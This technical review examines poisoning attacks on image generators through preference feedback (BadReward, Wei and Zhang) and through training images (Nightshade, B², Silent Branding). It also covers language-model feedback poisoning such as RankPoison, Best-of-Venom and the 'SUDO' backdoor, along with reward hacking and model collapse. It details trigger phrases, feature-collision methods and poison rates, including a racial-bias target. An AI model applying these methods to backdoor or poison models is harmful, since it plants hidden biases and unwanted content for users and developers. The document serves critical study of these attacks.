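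$$\frac{(1-q)\,\delta}{\delta\sqrt{q(1-q)}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}$$

The size of the bonus cancels out. If one picture in sixteen has blood, its advantage is 3.9 whether the bonus is 2 points or 0.002. Once fifteen of the sixteen have blood, the one without blood has an advantage of −3.9, so the update pushes hard against it.

In practice the scores also differ for other reasons, which weakens the effect. With a bonus of 0.1, the advantage of the single bloody picture is about 0.9 if those other differences have a standard deviation of 0.1, and about 3 if the standard deviation is 0.02. So a small bias does the most harm when the reward model otherwise scores the pictures almost the same.

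Wang and colleagues replace the scores with win rates. A picture's win rate is the share of the other pictures in its group that it beats in direct comparisons. This reduces the effect of random scoring errors, but a consistent preference for blood isn't random. If the comparison model were poisoned in the same way, a bloody picture could win all fifteen of its comparisons. With the other pictures ranked evenly below it, its advantage would be about 1.6, which is less than 3.9 but still the largest in the group.

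A penalty for moving away from the original generator limits the change, though often not by much. In Lai and colleagues' solution, a bonus of $\delta$ multiplies the odds of the concept by $e^{\delta/\beta}$. Raising a concept from 7 percent of the pictures to 97 percent means multiplying its odds by more than 400, which requires $\delta/\beta$ of about 6. With $\beta = 0.1$, a bonus of about 0.6 points is enough.

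The attacker also depends on the concept appearing during tuning. If 7 percent of accident pictures contain blood, 69 percent of groups of sixteen include at least one picture with blood. At 2 percent, only 28 percent do. The developer chooses the prompts, and if the trigger rarely appears in them, few updates involve it. The concept can then spread only as far as the generator generalizes from similar prompts.

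### DPO learns from the pairs directly

DPO does not generate and score pictures during training, so the poisoned pairs have to supply the concept themselves. Each pair's pull weakens as the generator learns, from a strength of 0.5 when the preferred and rejected pictures have equal implicit reward to below 0.05 once the preferred picture leads by 3 points. In reinforcement learning with normalised scores, a larger bonus does not weaken the push towards pictures with the concept, which weakens only as those pictures become common. In one pass through the data, DPO uses each poisoned pair once and takes 98 percent of its steps on honest pairs, whereas reinforcement learning applies the poisoned score to every picture it generates for a trigger prompt.

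When the concept is visible in the preferred images of the poisoned pairs, DPO trains the generator to reproduce it. For example, if the preferred pictures of old people all have glasses, the generator learns to draw old people with glasses.

The clean-label version is less straightforward because it depends on a different encoder. SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 train on compressed arrays of numbers that a network called a variational autoencoder (VAE) produces from each picture, and CLIP's image encoder plays no part. If the attacker has altered a picture of an old man without glasses only so that CLIP represents it like one with glasses, the compressed version will still mostly represent a man without glasses, and the generator will learn to draw that. To teach the concept through DPO, the altered picture would have to match the target in the VAE's compressed form. Developers usually keep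 the VAE frozen while fine-tuning the generator, so the same principle applies, but an alteration that works for one route may not work for the other. An attacker who doesn't know which method the developer will use has to guess, or find an alteration that fools both networks within the same pixel limit.

### How often the concept appears

After poisoning, the target concept appeared in up to 96.88 percent of pictures from SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5. Results varied widely with the attacker's goal, and one attack, involving cats in anime style, failed.

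The 2025 version describes that variation on the older generators in detail. Duan and colleagues poisoned 3 percent of the pairs and ran 800 steps of reinforcement learning. They made the poisoned pictures with Stable Diffusion 3.5, SDXL and CogView4, and tested each result on 100 training prompts and 100 new prompts that a language model wrote with the trigger. They chose black skin as the target for "attractive lady" because they wanted to show that the attack can introduce a racial bias.

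| Trigger and target concept | Generator under attack | Clean, training prompts | Poisoned, training prompts | Clean, new prompts | Poisoned, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "old", eyeglasses | Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 9% | 80–98% | 11% | 34–81% |
| "old", eyeglasses | SD Turbo | 11% | 92–100% | 10% | 80–89% |
| "attractive lady", black skin | Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 17% | 71–92% | 13% | 34–80% |
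| "attractive lady", black skin | SD Turbo | 11% | 55–95% | 14% | 41–90% |
| "traffic accident", blood | Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 7% | 58–86% | 8% | 33–67% |
| "traffic accident", blood | SD Turbo | 3% | 17–88% | 2% | 6–75% |

The ranges reflect which generator made the poisoned pictures. On new prompts, the blood attack on SD Turbo reached 75 percent with pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, 11 percent with CogView4 and 6 percent with SDXL. The rate at which SD Turbo drew blood before the attack can't be the main reason for this gap, because it was the same in all three cases. SD Turbo did have the lowest starting rate, which fits the idea that reinforcement learning needs something to reinforce.

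The rates on new prompts better indicate what ordinary users would see, and they are lower in every row. When Duan and colleagues replaced the triggers with synonyms, such as "elderly" for "old" or "wreck" for "accident", the rates fell by 7 to 22 points but remained 3.8 to 10.6 times as high as in the clean generators. Working with synonyms makes the attack more useful to an attacker, since nobody has to type the exact phrase, but also somewhat easier to notice.

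At least some of the figures in the table come from the version of the attack in which the concept is visible in the preferred picture. For eyeglasses on SD Turbo, the three poisoned rates on training prompts are 92, 97 and 100 percent. A separate test in the same paper lists these values as the rates before the feature collision, and 77, 73 and 83 percent as the rates after it. Hiding the concept from the annotators thus lowered the rates by 15 to 24 points, but the clean-label attack still put glasses on about three quarters or more of the old people. The highest rates in the 2025 version should not be taken as the success rates for pictures that honest annotators would approve.

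### What people can see

The 2025 version describes the alterations as imperceptible, but its own measurements make that doubtful. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, a value-by-value comparison of the altered pictures with the originals, was 24.4 to 27.8 decibels. That means a typical change of 10 to 15 steps out of 255, several times the limit of 2 that Shafahi and colleagues used. Limiting changes to 8 steps would guarantee a ratio of at least 30 decibels. The altered pictures scored 0.86 to 0.87 on SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical pictures, and 0.21 to 0.23 on LPIPS, a learned measure of visible difference that equals 0 for identical pictures. Someone comparing an altered picture with its original would probably notice a faint texture, especially in smooth areas such as skies.

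Annotators, however, see the altered picture next to a worse one, without the original. In a blind study that Duan and colleagues ran for the 2026 version, annotators chose the altered picture in 91.67 percent of the pairs and flagged 0.83 percent as odd.

The study was small. If both percentages have the same denominator, the smallest number of judgements that produces them is 120, with 110 choices for the altered picture and one flag. With 120 independent judgements, the true rate of choosing the altered picture could range from about 85 to 95 percent, and the true rate of flags could be more than 4 percent. If a few people made all the judgements, the results are even weaker evidence about annotators in general. The study also measures only what people notice while choosing between two pictures, and they might notice more if told to look for tampering.

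The 91.67 percent is nonetheless high compared with Xu and colleagues' project, where two trained annotators agreed on only 65.3 percent of pairs. The difference presumably reflects how much worse the rejected pictures were. At 91.67 percent, about one poisoned pair in twelve would still get a label that works against the attack. In the earlier example with 45 honest accident pairs and 900 poisoned ones, the win rate for blood would be about 89 percent instead of 96, even if the collision were perfect. An attacker could make up for this modest loss with more pairs.

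Double-checking every annotation, as Xu and colleagues' inspectors did, would only confirm that the annotators had picked the better picture.

The study doesn't test the other assumption, that the attacker knows the encoder. This assumption is realistic if the developer uses CLIP or BLIP unchanged, because both are public. It is less realistic if the developer fine-tunes the encoder on the preference data, because the attacker has to submit the altered pictures before that training and can only match pictures in the encoder's original version.

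## Comparison with other poisoning attacks

Most published attacks on image generators poison the captioned pictures that developers train on. Many developers scrape those pictures from the web or download them from dataset-sharing sites, so an attacker may only have to publish some. BadReward and Wei and Zhang's attack instead work through people's preferences, using the labels and choices with which developers adjust a generator they have already trained. The two kinds of attack differ in what the attacker has to control, how much data the attack needs, which prompts it affects, and whether later training removes its effects.

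### Attacks through training images

Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, made image generators draw the wrong thing for an everyday word. When they poisoned "dog" with "cat" as the replacement, prompts for a dog returned cats. They proposed that artists and companies could protect their work by publishing altered copies to deter developers from scraping it without permission.

Like BadReward's clean-label version, the attack relies on feature collision. The attacker alters correctly captioned photographs of dogs so that the generator's image encoder represents them like pictures of cats, and the generator then learns to connect the word "dog" with the features of a cat. The attacker makes the cat pictures with an open generator and the prompt "a photo of cat", so they all show typical cats. The poisoned pictures therefore all change the network in the same direction, while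 the effects of ordinary training pictures partly cancel because those pictures vary so much.

Shan and colleagues needed only about 100 poisoned images for a successful attack. In most of their tests, they updated a pretrained generator with 100,000 new images, so the poison made up about 0.1 percent of the update. Even 50 poisoned images gave a success rate of 70 to 80 percent. So few images can be enough because any one subject appears in only a small share of the training pictures. In LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million captioned images, more than 92 percent of the nouns in the captions each relate to less than 0.2 percent of the pictures, even counting words with similar meanings. At that rate, an update of 100,000 images would contain fewer than 200 clean pictures related to the subject to counteract the poison.

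*Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models* (Naseh, Roh and colleagues, 2024) describes B², an attack meant to add a feature to a picture that otherwise fits the prompt. The paper appeared at USENIX Security in 2025 as *Backdooring Bias into Stable Diffusion Models*, but the figures here come from the 2024 preprint. The attacker chooses two ordinary words, such as "president" and "writing", asks Midjourney for pictures of a bald president in a red tie writing something, and deletes the baldness and the tie from the captions. Fine-tuning on 400 such pictures, along with 400 harmless ones for each word on its own, teaches the model to associate the word pair with the unmentioned features. Naseh and colleagues estimate that the poisoned pictures cost $13 to $18.

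They tested six attacks on varied prompts that contained both words. The share of pictures with a bald president in a red tie rose from 12 to 65 percent, and the share showing Einstein in a top hat, for prompts containing "Einstein" and "writing", rose from 7 to 47 percent. Five of the attacks multiplied the original rate by roughly 4 to 8. The weakest, which made Chinese people look old in pictures of them eating, raised the rate from 44 to 69 percent.

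In *Silent Branding Attack* (CVPR 2025), Jang, Choi and colleagues presented a poisoning attack that uses no trigger words. They inserted a brand logo into existing pictures, in places where it would look natural, and left the captions unchanged. The attack works because a generator reproduces visual patterns that recur in its training pictures, even if no caption mentions them. A prompt for a backpack on a sunny hill might then produce a backpack with the logo on it.

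Without a trigger, the attack needed twenty times as much poisoned data to reach about the same success rate. When Jang and colleagues put the logo into 25 percent of the training pictures, 10.5 percent of the generated ones contained it. When they put it into all of them, 45 percent did. They also tried a version with a trigger, adding the phrase "4K, high quality" to the captions of the poisoned pictures. For prompts with that phrase, poisoning only 5 percent of the data put the logo into 45.5 percent of the generated pictures.

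### The two routes side by side

| Attack | What the attacker supplies | Amount of poison in the tests | Prompts affected | After later clean training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightshade | Correctly captioned images with altered pixels | About 100 images, or 0.1% of an update | One word and related words | 84% success after 200,000 clean images |
| B² | Images with one feature missing from the caption | 400 images, down to 0.2% of the data | Two words together, and partly each word alone | Weaker, but above the clean model's rate after 50,000 clean images |
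| Silent Branding | Images with an inserted logo | 25–100% of images | All | No direct test |
| Wei and Zhang's label flips | False preferences | 20% of labels | All | No direct test |
| BadReward | Image pairs for honest annotators to label | 2% of pairs, or about 900 | One phrase and its synonyms | No direct test |

An attacker who poisons training images doesn't need access to the developer's organisation, but the attack only works if the developer collects the images. Poisoning feedback requires getting into the labelling process or onto the platform, and BadReward's clean-label version also requires knowing the encoder. Shan and colleagues relaxed the equivalent requirement for image poisoning by making the poisoned images with one generator and training a different one on them. With 200 poisoned images, the success rate was at least 72 percent for every combination of their four models.

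The percentages in the table are hard to compare because the datasets differ in size. BadReward's 2 percent is 900 pairs, or 1,800 images, far more than Nightshade's 100. As with BadReward's accident pairs, the amount of honest data on the same subject is a better guide to how much poison an attack needs. An attack on every prompt competes with all the honest data, which helps explain why Silent Branding and Wei and Zhang's flips need a fifth or more of the data. Nightshade also needed far more poison to make Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) bad at drawing things in general. Shan and colleagues had to poison about 250 concepts with 100 images each. If the update again contained 100,000 clean images, these 25,000 poisoned images made up 20 percent of it.

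All the attacks with a trigger affect more prompts than their design suggests. When Nightshade poisoned one concept in SDXL with 100 images, its success rate was 85 percent for that concept, 76 percent for its nearest neighbours in meaning, and only 5 percent for distant concepts. B² should activate only when a prompt contains both trigger words. But after the attack that made professors female in prompts with "professor" and "cinematic", "professor" alone produced a woman in 60 percent of pictures, up from 15 percent. Adding "cinematic" raised this only to 69 percent. BadReward leaks to synonyms in a similar way, so leakage probably depends more on how generators represent related words than on where the poison enters.

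### The direct comparison

Duan and colleagues compared BadReward with Nightshade and B² on SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5, using the same six combinations of trigger and concept on each model. Compared with the stronger of the other two attacks in each of these 12 settings, BadReward had a higher concept appearance rate in seven, the same rate in one and a lower rate in four.

That count overstates BadReward's performance, because it uses the better of two results in every setting, one from Diffusion-DPO and one from Flow-GRPO. The developer chooses the fine-tuning method, so the attacker can't pick whichever works better. With DPO alone, BadReward won five settings, tied one and lost six. With Flow-GRPO alone, it won three and lost nine. An attacker who poisoned training images could have used B² throughout, since it beat Nightshade in all 12 settings. Nightshade may have done worse because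 Shan and colleagues built it to replace one subject with another, not to add a detail.

The averages of the published rates also favour B²:

| Attack | Average rate on SDXL | Average rate on Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Settings won against B² |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 5% | – |
| Nightshade | 66% | 75% | 0 of 12 |
| B² | 74% | 81% | – |
| BadReward with Diffusion-DPO | 75% | 71% | 5 of 12 |
| BadReward with Flow-GRPO | 67% | 67% | 3 of 12 |

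Much of the gap on Stable Diffusion 3.5 comes from one combination, cats in anime style. B² reached 63 percent on it, while BadReward reached 16 percent with DPO and 2 percent with Flow-GRPO. Without this combination, the averages are 84 percent for B², 82 percent for BadReward with DPO and 80 percent with Flow-GRPO. The unpoisoned generator drew no anime cats in 256 pictures, and Duan and colleagues suggest that it can hardly draw them in the flat style of the attacker's pictures. Poisoned training images avoid this problem because they supply the missing content.

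Some of the individual wins are also too narrow to mean much. For strawberries on Stable Diffusion 3.5, BadReward with DPO beat B² by 96.9 to 95.4 percent, a difference of about four pictures if each rate comes from 256 pictures. The two routes are about equally effective in this comparison, although B²'s pictures visibly contain the concept, unlike BadReward's preferred pictures.

Poisoned training images take effect sooner than poisoned feedback. Duan and colleagues poisoned 2 percent of the data in each type of attack and tracked the concept appearance rate on Stable Diffusion 3.5. When they trained directly on poisoned images, the rate for every combination was above the clean level after the first 128 of 768 poisoned samples. Under Flow-GRPO, which uses reinforcement learning, it rose gradually, along with the average reward. Their explanation is that supervised training shows the generator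 the target concept directly, while reinforcement learning has to build up a small reward advantage over many updates.

Small groups in Flow-GRPO probably add to the delay. Duan and colleagues used groups of four pictures, and the clean generator put blood in 4.7 percent of accident pictures, so at first only about one group in six contained a bloody picture for the poisoned preference to reward. A developer who tunes only briefly might stop before the poison has much effect. However, the measurements used the training prompts, so they are weak evidence of how soon other users would notice.

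### Whether poisoned feedback lasts longer

Duan and colleagues also report that honest preference fine-tuning can weaken an earlier attack. They first poisoned Stable Diffusion 3.5 through its training images, so that prompts mentioning a joker produced pictures of Donald Trump. They then applied Flow-GRPO with ImageReward as an honest reward model, and the attack gradually lost its effect. They cite similar evidence from language models. Since preference fine-tuning usually comes last, attacks on feedback may last longer than attacks on earlier stages. Duan and colleagues suggest this when they call the vulnerabilities of preference fine-tuning "in some cases more persistent" than those of supervised fine-tuning.

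The joker experiment only weakly supports that inference. It covers one combination of trigger and concept, and the paper illustrates the decline with pictures but gives no rates. All the fine-tuning prompts were also about jokers, so every update helped correct the poisoned behaviour. A developer who doesn't know the trigger would have no reason to choose such prompts. If one prompt in a thousand mentioned a joker, the same number of updates would provide a thousandth as much correction.

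An unpoisoned reward model should also give this poison low scores, because a picture of Trump poorly matches most prompts about a joker. A poisoned detail that people don't mind might survive much better. Duan and colleagues measured how often their unpoisoned reward models preferred a picture with the target concept to one without it. ImageReward preferred blood in accident pictures only 8 percent of the time, but it preferred strawberries in pictures of fruit 52 percent of the time and eyeglasses on old people 54 percent of the time. Fine-tuning with the unpoisoned ImageReward should therefore remove blood but do little to remove glasses.

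The effects of poisoned training images can persist through a lot of clean training. Shan and colleagues poisoned one concept in Stable Diffusion 2 with 500 images and then trained the model on 200,000 clean ones. The attack grew weaker but still succeeded 84 percent of the time. Naseh and colleagues trained their poisoned models on between 5,000 and 50,000 clean images. The biased feature became less frequent with more clean images but remained more common than in an unpoisoned model.

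These results are compatible with the joker experiment if the effect of later training depends on how much of it concerns the trigger. Shan and colleagues picked their clean images at random, so for most concepts fewer than 400 of the 200,000 would have been relevant. In the joker experiment, all the later training was relevant. A fair test would give the same amount of relevant clean training to a generator poisoned through images and to one poisoned through feedback. Duan and colleagues' main experiments don't include such a test because they stop when the poisoned fine-tuning ends.

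Developers usually release a generator straight after preference fine-tuning, which gives poisoned feedback an advantage because no later training weakens the attack. The advantage disappears if the developer runs another round with honest data. A self-consuming loop has no final stage, so more rounds of curation always follow the false choices.

Poison can also outlast the generator that first contained it. Jang and colleagues trained new models on pictures generated by their poisoned ones. In three of four trials, the logo appeared in 43 to 51 percent of the first model's pictures and 35 to 43 percent of the second's. In the fourth, the rate fell from 18 to 7 percent. A company that retrains on its own output could pass on a logo like this, unless users tended to reject the pictures containing it. A poisoned preference dataset could also persist if several developers used it, or if one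 developer used the resulting reward model for several generators. In these cases, or if poisoned pictures stay on the web, cleaning one generator would not be enough.

### Attacks on language-model feedback

Researchers studied false preferences in language models before image generators. *RLHFPoison* and Wei and Zhang's work differ in how they choose which labels to change. *RLHFPoison* introduces RankPoison, which reverses 5 percent of the labels in a preference dataset to make a chatbot's answers longer. Length matters because many companies charge by the amount of text. RankPoison first finds pairs in which annotators preferred the shorter answer. It keeps those whose two answers get nearly equal scores from a reward model trained on unaltered labels, then reverses the pairs with the largest difference in length.

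RankPoison thus favours near-ties, while Wei and Zhang's gap rule reverses the strongest preferences. The rules differ because Wei and Zhang want the model to get worse in general, whereas RankPoison is meant to change one property while everything else looks normal. The chatbot poisoned with RankPoison gave a longer answer than the clean one to 73 percent of prompts, compared with 57 percent when the attacker reversed a random selection of the pairs in which the shorter answer had won. The share of harmful answers rose from 7.4 percent to 9.9 percent with RankPoison and to 13.7 percent with the random selection. An attacker with a narrow target in image data could also reverse near-ties, which would look like ordinary disagreement about taste.

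In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added new preference pairs instead of reversing labels. They aimed to make a language model mention a chosen name, such as Coca-Cola or Pfizer, positively or negatively without any trigger. They added 2,000 pairs to one collection of about 44,000. On average, the reward model preferred the planted answers to the original winners 22 percent of the time before the attack and 88 percent afterwards. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at 72 percent, so a developer who checked only that number would have seen nothing wrong.

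Baumgärtner and colleagues used a training procedure called Best-of-N, which closely resembles a self-consuming loop. The language model writes 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best one, and the language model trains on the picks. They ran three rounds, and the planted kind of answer generally became more frequent with each. In most experiments a single round could double its frequency, well below the 32-fold limit for choosing one answer from 32. The result still supports Duan and colleagues' proposal, made for images, that repetition amplifies a small bias.

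The attack also put the planted answers into the supervised training data, so the language model had already learned to write them before the reward model was used to select answers. When Baumgärtner and colleagues used separate data for the two steps, the attack became less effective. Like the failure on anime cats, this suggests that poisoned preferences work better if the model has already learned the content in some other way.

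Rando and Tramèr's 2023 attack targeted a chatbot's safety training. According to *RLHFPoison* and Baumgärtner and colleagues, it added a secret word such as "SUDO" to prompts in the preference data and made the labels favour harmful answers. After training, the chatbot was more likely to give harmful answers whenever a prompt contained the word. *RLHFPoison* calls the attack unrealistic because annotators can usually change only the rankings, not the prompts, and because a recurring odd word is easy to find. BadReward avoids the second problem by using ordinary phrases.

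A jailbreak of this kind only partly carries over to image generators. BadReward shows that false preferences can make a generator more likely to depict blood. But some image services also check the finished picture with a separate filter, which poisoning the generator does not disable. The length attack has no direct counterpart, because the user or the service usually fixes the size of a picture. The closest equivalent might be promoting a general visual property, such as strong colours, across all prompts.

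Feature collision works much better for images than for text, because every edit to a sentence changes a character or word, which a careful reader could notice. Baumgärtner and colleagues therefore disguised their planted answers by making them similar to the original winners in wording and meaning. A careful reviewer would still find the name in a planted answer, but would not see the blood or the glasses in a clean-label image pair.

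## Whether the generated images stay plausible

Most people who use a poisoned generator never see its training data, so they can notice the attack only in the pictures. Their plausibility involves four separate questions. The first is whether each picture looks real, without melted hands or stray noise. The second is whether the set is varied, or whether every prompt for a cat returns much the same cat. The third is whether each picture fits its prompt, and the fourth is whether the mix of pictures matches what people want.

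An attack can pass every test but the last. Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew a bald person for 9 percent of prompts about a CEO before the BadReward attack, and for 92 percent after the attack poisoned it through Diffusion-DPO. A bald CEO can look real and fits the prompt. The variety in this feature also hardly changed, since nearly all the portraits had hair before the attack and nearly all were bald after it.

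### What selection can and cannot do

A self-consuming loop can be expected to keep producing plausible pictures because its update rule multiplies each image's old probability by some factor, which only changes the proportions of what the generator already draws. If the generator never draws a certain kind of malformed picture, no pattern of choices can introduce it. The factor is also limited. In Wei and Zhang's experiments, the reward model keeps half of the generated images, so no kind of picture can more than double its share in a round. A malformed kind that makes up one picture in 100,000 could reach at most about 1 percent after ten rounds, even if every selection favoured it.

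This argument is much weaker for faults that are already fairly common. Suppose 5 percent of a generator's pictures are malformed, and a corrupted reward model always picks a malformed picture when a pair contains one. If each new generator reproduced its training data exactly, the share of malformed pictures would rise to 10, 19, 34 and 56 percent over four rounds. Honest users dislike malformed pictures, so an attacker who reverses their preferences would favour them.

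Reward-based fine-tuning also leaves a probability of zero at zero, at least in the exact solution, which multiplies each probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. But this factor has no upper limit, unlike the one for selection. With $\beta = 0.1$, one more point of reward multiplies a picture's odds by about 22,000, which would raise a kind that makes up one picture in 100,000 to 18 percent of the output. A diffusion model gives almost every picture some minute probability, so fine-tuning could make pictures common that the original model almost never produces.

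### Errors that build up over rounds

The argument also assumes that each new generator reproduces its training data exactly. Real generators make small errors, and the next generator learns them. Researchers call the resulting decline "model collapse."

Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models*, show that a diffusion model drifts even when its training is perfect. The network's estimates become unstable as the noise approaches zero, so the program stops slightly early and leaves a trace of noise in the finished picture. The next generator treats that trace as part of the picture and adds its own. If a share $\alpha$ of each training set consists of fresh real images, the output settles at

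$$\alpha\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}(1-\alpha)^k\,S_{k+1}$$

where $S_n$ is the distribution of real pictures after $n$ doses of this noise. With half real images, half of the output has had one dose, a quarter has had two, and so on, for an average of two. With a fifth real images the average is five. As the real share approaches zero, the limit approaches pure noise.

The doses blur fine structure much faster than broad structure. Suppose the real data form two clusters at −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, and each dose corresponds to 0.01 units of diffusion time. Under Khelifa and colleagues' formula, the clusters stay distinct for 55 doses and then merge. By then the generator has filled the gap between them with pictures that were rare in the real data, which reweighting alone could not do. Khelifa and colleagues also prove that the accumulation disappears in the long run if the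 program stops closer to zero noise in each successive round.

Other errors make the images more alike. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes a simple Gaussian case in which a model that trains only on its own samples loses all its variance, so its outputs become nearly identical. A loop can therefore end with noisier pictures or with more similar ones, depending on which error dominates. According to *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models* (2026), in earlier experiments either visual quality or diversity collapsed within a few rounds unless each round included enough fresh data. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes collapse as a shift from generalisation to memorisation. A generator that mostly copies its training pictures could still produce sharp images, but with less variety.

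These analyses leave out users' choices, which might make a considerable difference. Honest users tend to reject noisy or distorted pictures, which removes some of the errors before the next round of training. Malicious users who prefer bad pictures would choose the distorted ones instead, and collapse would then help them.

### The CIFAR-10 pictures

The main evidence on image quality under a curation attack is a set of samples in the appendix to Wei and Zhang's paper. The samples come from a generator retrained on honest selections, one under the gradient attack, and one trained on equal parts of attacked and real images. Wei and Zhang describe the samples as "not distorted to the point of being unrecognizable" but with a noticeable change in diversity.

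Honest selection also changed the variety of images, so a company could tell a successful attack from successful curation only by checking which classes had become common.

Wei and Zhang conclude that image quality does not significantly degrade, but they give no quality score. The samples are weak support because CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, too small to show the faults people complain about in generated images, such as extra fingers. The share of images in each class can't substitute for a quality score either, because the classifier has to assign every picture to one of ten classes, even if the picture is unrecognizable.

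The design of the experiment also makes good image quality likely. The simulated users care only about the class, so a blurred airplane earns the same reward as a sharp one, and an attack that reverses their preferences does not favour ugly images. Real users do care about quality, so the same algorithm trained on their choices would probably favour flawed images as well as unpopular subjects. The experiment shows that an attack can change the subject matter while keeping the images recognisable, but it provides little evidence about what would happen with real users' preferences.

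### Pictures that score well and look bad

Reward hacking during reinforcement learning can damage pictures more directly. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) tuned Janus-Pro, an open image generator from DeepSeek, with four different rewards and no attacker. Training on Human Preference Score v2 gave oversaturated pictures, and training on an object detector gave simple scenes with an object in the middle. All four rewards caused structural faults, such as distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

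Hong and colleagues then collected 202 pairs of pictures in which only one picture had such faults. ImageReward scored the picture without them higher in 68 percent of pairs. Human Preference Score v2 did so in 53 percent, about as good as guessing, and a widely used aesthetic score did so in only 42 percent. These automatic scores can therefore stay high while the pictures acquire obvious faults.

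However, tuning with any of the four rewards raised Janus-Pro's score on WISE, a benchmark that includes a realism score, from 0.36 to between 0.41 and 0.48. When Hong and colleagues added a reward that penalises visible faults, the score rose to between 0.56 and 0.58. Reinforcement learning had improved the pictures on average while introducing new faults. *GARDO* (2025) reports a clearer loss, in which Flow-GRPO improved a generator's score for rendering text correctly but reduced image quality.

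*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026) explains the problem as an accidental adversarial attack by the training program. A reward model is "sharp" around a picture if tiny changes to the pixels change the score a lot. Kim and Sim measure this as the drop from the picture's score to the lowest score of any picture within a small distance of it. Some tuning methods follow the gradient of the reward back through the picture, and where the reward is sharp, that gradient may point towards pixel changes that raise the score without visibly improving the picture.

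They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 in this way and tracked sharpness during training. Greater sharpness correlated with lower scores from two other reward models (−0.80 and −0.67). Both sharpness and scores change during training, so the correlations don't prove that sharpness caused the decline. Their remedy provides better evidence. It scores a slightly worsened copy of each picture, which removes the advantage of isolated peaks. This improved the scores from all three reward models in nearly every setting, and 17 annotators preferred the look of the resulting pictures in 57 to 65 percent of comparisons.

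BadReward's altered pictures deliberately exploit the same weakness. A tuning method that follows the reward's gradient might therefore raise a poisoned reward model's score by adding a faint pattern that the encoder represents like blood, without drawing any blood, and the attack would fail. Flow-GRPO is less exposed to this because it uses only the scores of finished pictures, not their gradients. Duan and colleagues did not test gradient-following methods.

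### BadReward's measurements

Duan and colleagues used three automatic scores to compare each generator's images before and after poisoning. They tested 1,920 prompts without triggers and 1,920 trigger prompts from their six attack goals.

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two sets of pictures. A network turns every picture into a list of features, and the program calculates the average $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the features in each set. The distance is

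$$\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower value means more similar sets. FID rises if pictures look less real, if they become less varied, or if their subjects change, and the number alone does not distinguish these causes.

CLIPScore compares CLIP's representations of a picture and its prompt, so it mainly measures how well the picture fits the prompt. PickScore, the reward model that Kirstain and colleagues trained on Pick-a-Pic, combines aesthetics, general preference and fit to the prompt, as *Reward Score Matching* (2026) points out. A lower PickScore therefore doesn't show which of the three got worse.

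| Prompts | Score | SDXL before | SDXL after | Stable Diffusion 3.5 before | Stable Diffusion 3.5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | FID (lower is closer) | 51.34 | 49.02 | 47.41 | 46.42 |
| Ordinary | CLIPScore | 28.65 | 28.84 | 29.05 | 28.92 |
| Ordinary | PickScore | 22.77 | 22.80 | 22.83 | 22.71 |
| Trigger | FID (lower is closer) | 58.52 | 70.77 | 53.97 | 63.79 |
| Trigger | CLIPScore | 28.41 | 26.85 | 29.00 | 28.14 |
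| Trigger | PickScore | 22.81 | 21.37 | 22.80 | 21.59 |

On ordinary prompts, CLIPScore and PickScore changed by less than 0.7 percent and FID improved slightly. The reference set for FID was 1,920 pictures from Flux, another image generator, rather than photographs, so the improvement doesn't mean that the pictures became more realistic. Duan and colleagues think FID improved because the preference data include many Flux pictures, so tuning moved both generators towards Flux.

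These figures support the claim that most users would see no difference, with two reservations. First, small changes in PickScore can accompany visible damage. In one of Kim and Sim's runs, the reward used for training rose from 24.02 to 25.59 while PickScore fell only from 21.02 to 20.96, yet they present this method as an example of declining visual quality. Second, the comparison seems to lack a generator tuned the same way on clean data. Liu and colleagues raised Stable Diffusion 3.5's PickScore by 1.59 points by using it as the reward. If clean tuning would have produced even part of that gain, a PickScore that stays level on ordinary prompts means the poison deprived users of an improvement.

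### A change of content or a loss of quality

On trigger prompts, FID rose by 20.9 percent for SDXL and 18.2 percent for Stable Diffusion 3.5. Duan and colleagues write that this is "not a generic quality collapse" but the intended effect of adding the target concept. That is a reasonable reading, because if most pictures of fruit contain strawberries, their features move away from those of the reference set however well the generator draws strawberries. FID also barely changed on ordinary prompts, which rules out general damage to the generator.

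They also suggest that the attack harms neither prompt adherence nor image quality, even on trigger prompts, because CLIPScore fell by at most 5.5 percent and PickScore by at most 6.3 percent. Percentages are misleading for PickScore because it ranks pictures by the Bradley–Terry rule, under which only differences between scores have a meaning. If the published scores use the model's usual scale, the 1.44-point fall for SDXL means that a typical picture from the clean model would beat one from the poisoned model about 81 percent of the time. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, the 1.21-point fall corresponds to 77 percent.

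These falls in PickScore are similar in size to the gap between SDXL and the much older Stable Diffusion 1.5. In Kim and Sim's tests, unmodified SDXL scored 1.29 points higher than Stable Diffusion 1.5 on one set of prompts and 2.01 points higher on another. Poisoning SDXL therefore undid much of the PickScore gain from one generation of models to the next, though only for trigger prompts. CLIPScore fell by 1.56 for SDXL and 0.86 for Stable Diffusion 3.5, both more than the 0.59 gap between the two clean generators on the same prompts.

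Some of the drop in PickScore probably reflects what the pictures show rather than how well they are made. For four of the six attack goals, both of Duan and colleagues' unpoisoned reward models scored the picture without the target concept higher more than half the time, and PickScore may well do the same. A well-drawn picture of a bloody accident could score lower simply because people would rather not see blood. When the concept is black skin, a lower score would point to bias in the scoring model rather than a worse picture.

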